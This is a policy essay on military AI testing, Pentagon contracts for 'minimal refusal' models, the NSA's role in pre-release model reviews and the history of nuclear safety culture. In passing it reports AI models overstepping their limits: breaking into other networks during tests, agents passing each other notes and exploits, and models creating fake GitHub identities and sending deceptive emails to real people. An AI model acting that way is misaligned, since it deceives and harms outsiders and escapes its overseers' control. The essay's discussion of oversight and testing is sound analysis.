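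Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the answer a missed opportunity. He said he had always talked publicly about testing, and that the official could simply have promised to work through the companies' test results with them. He was relaxed about experiments, but he thought that for operational use the government needed both the companies' results and the ability to run its own tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that proper testing takes much longer than the awards had allowed.

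Of the four companies, only Anthropic replied to DefenseScoop. It cited its "rigorous safety testing", an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, and public leaderboards on which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding made-up answers. None of this evidence concerns a military task. Anthropic also said it does not share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Pentagon's manual tells testers to seek access that includes these weights.

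Through the defense authorisation act for 2026, Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. By then the eight companies that reached agreements in May 2026 may have had AI on classified networks for more than a year. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people use it each year, so a powerful model used by a small targeting team could go unassessed. Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

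### How many trials a reliability claim needs

A short calculation shows why this kind of testing is slow. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

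(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites safety integrity levels as an example of thresholds that engineers already use. Each level sets how often a protective system may fail when it is needed, and the rule of three gives the number of trials needed to test for that rate.

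| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million. If an expert needed one minute to judge each answer, 3,000 trials would take 50 hours, but 3 million would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. If testers saw one failure, they would need about 4.7/*p* trials in total to show a rate below *p*, or 4,700 for a rate of one in a thousand.

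Automated grading can make this many trials practical for tasks with a clear right answer, but it cannot make the trials independent. Three thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because a model that misinterprets the question will probably get most of the rewordings wrong. The trials also count only for the version of the model that testers examined. A developer that retrains its model every few months would have to repeat at least some of the tests each time, and Directive 3000.09 requires something similar for weapons.

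### Why civilian tests don't carry over

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system, but civilian prompts aren't a fair sample of military work. If one in ten of a military unit's requests involves something absent from the civilian tests, such as radio intercepts in a regional dialect, and the model gets 1% of those wrong, it fails on one in a thousand of the unit's requests. A million perfect civilian trials would not have revealed this, since none of them included an intercept.

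Khlaaf and West write that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, which helped identify targets, even though such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. A translation error can then pass into a second system that recommends targets, and into the estimate of how many civilians a strike would harm.

War also changes how often a model fails. Most civilian users want the model to work, but an enemy will search for inputs that make it fail and use them repeatedly. A failure rate measured in peacetime could therefore be too low even if the testers sampled the right tasks, so military testers have someone play the enemy.

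What counts as a failure can also change. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to rank targets for drone strikes. That refusal is correct by OpenAI's public standards, but it would be an error in a military planning office with lawful authority to carry out strikes.

### Claude Gov and the "mission models"

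Developers have therefore made versions of their models for national security customers. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025. It said these models refused less often when working with classified material and were better at handling intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data. It also said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. This testing gives some reassurance about the dangers Anthropic looks for in every model, but it would miss faults that appear only in national security work.

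Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out the values and behavior it trains Claude to have, covers only its general-access models. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. Readers therefore can't assume that it describes how Claude Gov behaves.

The evidence about OpenAI's military models is more disputed. The Pentagon released a contract document, P00003, that lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. It defines mission models as models that are for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003.

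Both parties deny that the phrase reached the final contract. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document looked like an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, gave a narrower denial that covers only current contracts, saying the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

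At first, a Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon aide then suggested that the document might be a draft but could not explain how it had been released. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The request had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft.

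OpenAI's account is specific, and it is plausible because officials do make mistakes when they release hundreds of pages. The final text could confirm it, but everything under the same heading about mission models is blacked out in the February 27 version. In OpenAI's denial, Evans attributed the wording to the Pentagon, which shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, whether or not OpenAI agreed to supply one.

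It is unclear whether any published system card covers either company's military versions. A card for the ordinary model is a poor substitute, because extra training can change more than the developer intended. Researchers led by Xiangyu Qi at Princeton showed in 2023 that further training weakened the refusals of commercial language models even when the training data was harmless. A developer that trains a model to accept more requests about explosives, for example, therefore needs to retest how it handles requests about biological weapons. The developer could publish the results without revealing any military task.

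### What OpenAI controls, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also says it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work", and it criticises other developers for relaxing theirs and relying on usage policies. OpenAI could still provide a model that refuses much less than the public version, with other filters around it, without contradicting these statements.

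OpenAI argues that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. This makes sense for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it doesn't cover a drone that stays connected, or a model in an office that draws up a list of targets for a weapon to attack later. In those cases, preventing autonomous attacks would depend on the contract and the filters.

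OpenAI's safeguards include classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers for prohibited uses and that the company can update as it learns. Classifiers should be fairly good at catching requests that openly break a rule, but they can use only the information they are given. For example, a file of phone locations may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

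The company may also have less control over the stack than it did in February. NSPM-11 directs agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If a stricter filter blocked a command's daily work, officials could call that degradation.

The remaining safeguard is OpenAI's cleared staff, who could notice problems that the classifiers miss. OpenAI has not said how many cleared staff it has, how much they see, or whether they can stop a use they think is prohibited.

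Outsiders can read the contract passages that OpenAI chose to publish and see that the February 27 amendment has a section on oversight. They have to take almost everything else on trust, including how often the classifiers block a request and whether the Pentagon can appeal. The Pentagon may not be able to verify much more than the public can. In *Business of Military AI*, the Brennan Center doubts that the Pentagon has the data to check companies' proprietary systems.

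OpenAI's arrangement still has an advantage for testing, because a developer that runs the model itself can in principle count errors as they happen. Showing that a model is reliable takes an enormous number of realistic trials, and everyday use is the only practical source of so many. Anthropic could not count errors this way under its own Pentagon contract. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

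### Have developers lowered the military's standards?

Khlaaf and West think AI developers have weakened the safety standards that defense systems used to meet. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later in nuclear power. He thought experts should measure a risk but society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Engineers could then test a design against a limit they had not chosen for their own convenience.

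Nobody has set such a number for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers have filled this gap with their own idea of safety, which concerns what a model might be able to do or might intend, and have attached familiar engineering terms to it. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to help set targets for its safeguards. "Red-teaming" in cybersecurity means staging an attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds to intruders, but AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

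The paper calls this "safety revisionism". It warns that an official who reads that a model has a safety case and has passed red-teaming may assume that it meets the military's standards. It also argues that developers use the race with China to justify moving quickly, and so end up deciding how many deaths are acceptable. It recommends that the Pentagon return to its traditional methods and test each system for the task it will perform.

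The calculation above supports their case for testing each task separately. Their point about vocabulary is also persuasive. For example, when DefenseScoop asked Anthropic about testing for military use, the company replied about leaderboards.

They are less convincing about who lowered the standards. By their own account, a Pentagon task force chose to evaluate models by their general capabilities, and its successor chose "rapid user-centric experimentation". Hegseth cut the testing office to speed up procurement in general. The Pentagon's manual had never covered generative AI, so when language models arrived, the military had no settled standard to lower. Developers benefited from the lack of a standard but were not solely responsible for it.

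Khlaaf and West also dismiss too much of what developers test for. They call the danger of models acting on their own speculative, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. A test confined to the model's assigned job could easily miss behavior like that. The paper's claim that these models cannot solve problems unlike their training data also looks weaker now that one of them has found a new attack on lattice cryptography. A military model needs to be tested both on its assigned job and for dangerous behavior outside it.

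### When refusing is the mistake

There is a good case for a military model that refuses less than a public one, although Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". A public chatbot can't tell a chemistry student from a poisoner, so its developer accepts some unhelpful refusals to avoid helping the poisoner. Military users have been vetted, their superiors can trace what they asked, and the law of war governs what they do with the answer. Their work also involves subjects that a public model treats as warning signs. A medic may need to know how a nerve agent affects the body, and a bomb disposal team has to ask how a device works.

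Refusing military users can lead to deaths. Refusals are also a reliability problem, because a unit can't plan around software if it can't predict when the software will decline to help. Similarly, Directive 3000.09 on weapons counts the loss of an intended function as a failure, and it specifies that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

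This argument supports reducing refusals of legitimate requests, but a single refusal rate doesn't distinguish these from refusals the model should make. If a commander asks for help tracking American protesters, the model should decline. Training a model only to refuse less may make it more likely to answer the medic's question, but also more likely to help the commander.

The Pentagon could avoid this by limiting both how often the model refuses approved tasks and how often it carries out prohibited ones. Testers could measure both rates. To show with 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than one in a thousand prohibited requests, they would need it to refuse all of about 3,000 varied requests. The readable part of the disputed OpenAI document has a goal for refusals but no matching limit on compliance with prohibited requests, and it doesn't describe which requests the Pentagon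 wanted the model to accept.

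## What changes when a security agency runs the pre-release tests?

In pre-release testing, a government or outside body examines a new model before the public or customers can use it, to learn what it could do if misused. Military testers, by contrast, want to know whether a model can do a job. In the United States, a civilian agency was the first to do pre-release testing. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published reports on their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

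The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers. Openness about government tests was therefore already optional before the NSA had a formal role in them.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had by then renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the president's AI plan. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

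Under the May agreements, developers may hand over versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. An ordinary model usually refuses to write attack code, and a tester who sees only the refusal doesn't learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards or stole it. The modified version gives testers a better idea of the worst case, but they also need the ordinary version to see how well its safeguards hold.

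Some of this testing is classified, so classified testing began under a civilian agency, a month before the president gave the NSA its role.

CAISI was losing influence at the same time. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from that month that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

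In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

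The pause was either partial or short. NIST has since posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and an item on its successor, which came out in August. But these are easy cases, because publishing a Chinese model's flaws doesn't require an American company's consent and serves the government's aims. Publishing unflattering results about a model that an American developer had submitted would be stronger evidence of CAISI's openness.

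### What section 3 of the order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gives three officials 60 days to build a testing system: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, is only one of those they must consult.

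Subsection (a) creates the classified benchmark, which measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The order requires the director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives "as appropriate", but does not list NIST among them.

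Under the voluntary terms in subsection (b), a developer can give the government 30 days of early access and can ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. The developer can also help choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get access, so the public may wait longer. Earlier drafts of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under subsection (c), the order does not create mandatory licensing.

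The section sets no passing standard, and it does not require repairs or give anyone the power to delay a release when a test goes badly. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system could miss dangerous models if a big developer declines to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. If the NSA learns during a review that a model can break a common program, the clearinghouse could get the program fixed before customers have the model. This would improve safety, and a civilian tester without such a channel would find it harder to do.

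### The framework finished in August

On August 4, officials presented the finished framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House decided not to publish it, according to three people cited in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and companies outside the meeting did not learn what it contained. The order did not require the framework to be published, and it required secrecy only for the benchmark.

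Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who were briefed on it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that it applies to closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Several officials, rather than a single agency, run the review. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, which makes the test more realistic because an earlier version may behave differently from the one customers get.

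Late submission also means that a developer may use a new model inside the company for months before the agency tests it. In the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in early May while evaluating an unreleased model, and they later shared partial exploits through a kind of internal message board. A review in the last month before launch would come too late to catch something like that.

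The framework does limit internal use during the review itself. Companies must keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to an Axios report that Nolan quotes. These limits protect the model from theft and reduce the chance that it does damage inside the company. But developers now use their best models for their own research, so a company that volunteers one could lose some of that help for a month while a rival that stays out keeps working.

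The program excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter when someone finds a problem, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

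The government has a practical excuse, because the open models that worry it most are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. CAISI can test those models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2. But some American companies that release open weights complained to Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

A Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy. He agrees that nobody would accept a secret approval process for medicines, but doubts that the government is hiding a mature safety test, since the science for one doesn't exist yet. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming, which may help with offensive hacking as well as defense, and which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to keep test results secret for a while, but a weaker reason to hide the definition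 of a covered model. It also suggests that public safety may not be the program's main purpose.

### Which releases has the government stopped?

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. DiMolfetta concluded that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating. On December 6, VandeHei described a program that was much further along, writing that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them.

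He says in one sentence, without giving a source, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he doesn't attribute the rejections to the NSA. His article draws on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco, and he approves of the policy, so he had no obvious motive to make it sound sinister. But "several" could include two cases that fit his description and were already public.

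| Intervention | How the government acted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Export controls | Congressional Research Service (for one model); Axios |
| OpenAI delayed the broad rollout of GPT-5.6 and released it in stages | A White House request | Axios |
| "Several" models rejected or pulled back | Not stated | One unsourced sentence by VandeHei |

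Both public cases date from June, before the framework existed. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". GPT-5.6 reached the public in July. The government can therefore hold up a major release for weeks. In these cases it acted through the Commerce Department and the White House, and neither intervention required a security agency to run the tests.

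Nobody has published what the companies changed, so it is unclear whether the delays made anyone safer. David Sacks, the president's former chief adviser on AI, objected that restricting access to the best American models abandons the strategy of winning the race with China through innovation.

If VandeHei is right about further cases, the NSA has more influence than the text of the order suggests, and "voluntary" would be a poor description of it. The claim should be fairly easy to confirm, because a rejected model leaves traces, such as a missed launch date or customers who lost early access. A named example would be stronger evidence than another general account.

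### What security agencies know that civilian testers don't

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to red-team the top models. The claim is plausible for hacking because much of the most advanced work on breaking into networks happens in secret at NSA headquarters. A civilian tester can test whether a model solves published hacking exercises, but the NSA can also check whether the model has rediscovered a method that only intelligence agencies knew, or whether it would get past the defenses of a real military network.

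The best documented example of this advantage comes from nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. Because bomb design is "born classified", a company cannot simply hire chemists and physicists to compile the right answers and compare them with a model's. Without help from people with security clearances, the company may not recognise a dangerous answer.

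The NNSA's specialists probed Claude and gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or history. Anthropic used the list to write test prompts and build a classifier that scans conversations. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic was already running the classifier on real Claude conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

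The test used only hundreds of prompts. By the rule of three, even 300 harmless prompts without a false alarm would show only that the false alarm rate is probably below 1%, and a rate just under that could still affect many innocent users. In practice, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were just discussing them, and Anthropic needed a second check that considered more of the context.

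Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that a model never trained on sensitive nuclear data would look safe however well the NNSA questioned it. She is right that a reassuring result may be weak evidence about later models. The classifier is still useful, because it is designed to detect people trying to build a weapon, whether or not the current model could help them.

The partnership also shows that a security agency doesn't have to keep all of its work secret. The NNSA kept its knowledge of weapons classified but supplied a list that an ordinary company could use, and the public got a safeguard and a rough measure of how well it works. However, if the NNSA's stop-work orders of early 2026 applied to the safeguards project, a dispute over military contracts interrupted work that protects the public.

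### No replication and no public threshold

Outside researchers cannot repeat a classified test. If the NSA's questions are too easy, or its testers misread the results, only the few people with access can find the mistake. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that the order makes the problem worse by letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. A developer that disagrees with a decision has no public definition to cite.

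The NSA has sound reasons to keep its test questions secret, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test. Publishing a detailed threshold might also show an adversary which abilities worry the United States most. But these reasons don't justify all of the current secrecy. The NSA could publish a general description of the threshold, the number of models it has assessed and the number that crossed the threshold without revealing any questions.

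The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less about government pressure, because the Pentagon is an important sponsor of the centers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would let a hospital network or a foreign government know whether it could qualify.

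Collecting so much sensitive information about models in one place creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may target the federal systems that hold it.

### A benchmark for hacking only

The order's benchmark leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which are in CAISI's remit, and the possibility that a model acts against its operators' wishes. A test of cyber ability measures whether a model can break into a system when asked, but two models with the same score could differ completely in whether they would do so unasked.

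Two facts weaken this objection. CAISI still exists under its new name and has the lead on unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the president's new task force on AI agreed in October to commission a report that will cover biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity. But the NSA's tests now get most of the official attention, and developers have reason to prepare hardest for them because they might delay a launch.

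### When the evaluator's department is a customer

Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models." His agency uses models as well as testing them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the agency was using Mythos while its parent department argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The New York Times later reported that the agency used Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

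This could bias a review in either direction. An agency that wants good relations with a supplier and early use of its products may review a model leniently. NSPM-11, the president's memorandum on military AI, adds to that pressure by directing agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. But an agency that finds that a model is very good at breaking into foreign networks may want to delay its release so that nobody else has it. The NSA could also find software flaws during a review and keep some for its own use instead of passing them to the clearinghouse.

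There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. One episode suggests that the interests of government users don't always prevail. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos, two people told Defense One (2026). The restriction went ahead although it disrupted the NSA's work. But that decision came from outside the NSA, and if the agency ran the review, it would be both reviewer and user.

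The conflict is sharper for Anthropic than for its rivals because the Pentagon has shut the company out of its supply chain. If the NSA now designated an Anthropic model and delayed its release, the company could not show whether the reason was the model itself or its dispute with the Pentagon.

Defense and intelligence officials are also gaining a role in incident reporting. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Clayton leads, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other members are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. According to Stan, Michael will build the system developers will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other failures.

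The system could improve safety a good deal, because developers have so far reported such incidents to the government mostly by choice. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But a company negotiating a Pentagon contract may hesitate to report its worst incidents to a Pentagon official. The task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting, on October 15. The task force builds on a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed in September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

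### Proposals for a civilian home

OpenAI favored a civilian agency before the NSA took on its role in pre-release testing. In its March 2025 proposals for the president's AI plan, it asked for voluntary partnerships through a remodeled AI Safety Institute, which would be companies' single "front door" to the government. That August, it urged California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with such a federal agency. OpenAI had an obvious interest in dealing with one friendly office instead of fifty states, but that doesn't make a single office a bad idea.

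A bipartisan bill in Congress with a similar aim, the FRONTIER Act, would place the most capable models under civilian-led federal oversight. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", rather than inside the national security apparatus. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, makes a related complaint about the unpublished framework, saying that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only technology companies have read it.

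A civilian agency would lack the NSA's knowledge, which is a good reason to involve the NSA but not to put it in charge. CAISI's mandate already includes developing tests with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and the NNSA's work with Anthropic shows how a secretive agency can contribute without deciding everything. Senator Budd asks for much the same division of labor in his letter.

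Civilian status has not protected CAISI. The White House removed its director within days and, by the Journal's account, halted its reports, while it was still part of the Commerce Department. CAISI also has its own conflict of interest, because its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing American dominance of international standards. A law that only named a civilian agency would leave these weaknesses in place. The law would also need to require publication and make the director hard to dismiss.

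Some critics object to the testing regime whichever agency runs it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the current system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Moving it to the Commerce Department would address the secrecy but leave the de facto licensing in place.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has kept a civilian body at the center of its testing. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry, but it works with the defense ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the codebreaking agency GCHQ. According to Axios, Britain's security agencies got access to Mythos through the institute.

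The institute still publishes. In its first results, in May 2024, it used colors in place of the names of the five models it had tested, but it has since named them. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two, as Nolan reports. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

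The disclosure was awkward for both the institute and the companies. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers, and it admitted that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. It also said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, so readers knew not to count them as 19 separate incidents. The disclosure let other testers check their own setups for the same problem. The American framework gives outsiders no comparable assurance that they would hear about such an accident in an NSA test.

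Britain's example is good evidence that a tester can work with security agencies and still publish. The British institute tested some of the same models, which also weakens the idea that dangerous capabilities explain American secrecy. The difference seems to come mostly from White House decisions about who should lead and what they may publish.

The British institute works by agreement with the companies, most of them American, and cannot hold back a release. Publishing its findings does not fix this weakness, because a developer that disliked its reports could give it less access or less time. The US government buys from the same companies and controls their exports, so they find its requests much harder to refuse. An American civilian tester that published its findings could also use that leverage.

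## Did safety culture survive in organisations that worked for the military?

Testing helps only if the organisation acts on bad results, which depends on its safety culture. Safety culture has varied widely among organisations with a long history of defense work. American nuclear weapons plants hid radioactive releases from their neighbors for decades, while the submarine service, which is at least as secretive, became far safer.

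### Hanford's Green Run

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for bombs and released iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. From 1944 to 1947 the site put nearly 685,000 curies of it into the air, according to ACHRE, the presidential committee that investigated human radiation experiments in the 1990s. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 released about 15 to 24 curies of radioactive iodine.)

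Safety then improved without any outsider demanding it. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb program from the Army in 1947, and its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford let fuel cool for longer and cleaned the exhaust gas with scrubbers, which had cut its daily iodine releases by a factor of 1,000 by 1949.

That December, Hanford set these precautions aside for one night. The Air Force wanted to use Hanford to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off, but the site's emissions had fallen so low that aircraft could not detect them more than two miles away. The Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the site, agreed on a deliberate release. Workers processed "green" fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100 and left the scrubbers off. About 8,000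 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack.

The plan called for weather that would carry the gas away from the ground. The weather was unfavourable, but Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's own radiation safety division, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The cloud hung over the area for days, and some readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then thought to injure livestock. ACHRE judged the effects on public health "quite limited", but this was partly luck, because nobody yet knew that people, especially children, took in most of the iodine through milk from cows on contaminated pasture.

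Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, wrote that month that the risk had been negligible but that his safety staff would resist a repeat. The site therefore had people who would object to a dangerous experiment, but they objected afterward, in a report that the neighbors could not read.

Officials had kept the neighbors uninformed for years. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an Agriculture Department specialist to measure iodine in farm animals without telling the farmers. Some of this secrecy protected real military information, because the size of a release could help an enemy estimate plutonium output. But ACHRE distinguishes secrecy about why the government runs a risk from secrecy about the risk itself. Officials could perhaps have told people to keep their windows closed that night without mentioning Soviet plants.

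In 1984 a Hanford worker risked her clearance to phone Karen Dorn Steele, a local reporter, about a possible explosion at the site. Dorn Steele writes in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* that the call led to more tips and to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1986 the Energy Department, which had inherited the weapons plants, released 19,000 pages, including records of the Green Run. The government did not admit the Green Run's intelligence purpose until 1993, according to Goodman, a physicist who studied the releases.

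### A promoter that was also the regulator

The AEC's other well-known failure concerned civilian power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the commission three jobs: to continue making weapons, to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over the third job, and the official history it published describes how promotion and protection conflicted over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor core with water if the normal supply fails.

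Small-scale experiments had cast doubt on whether emergency cooling water would reach the reactor core. In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem, because it wanted to avoid a public debate that could slow reactor orders. Scientists at its national laboratories had reservations too. The hearings the AEC held to settle the matter ran for 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and revealed deep divisions among its experts.

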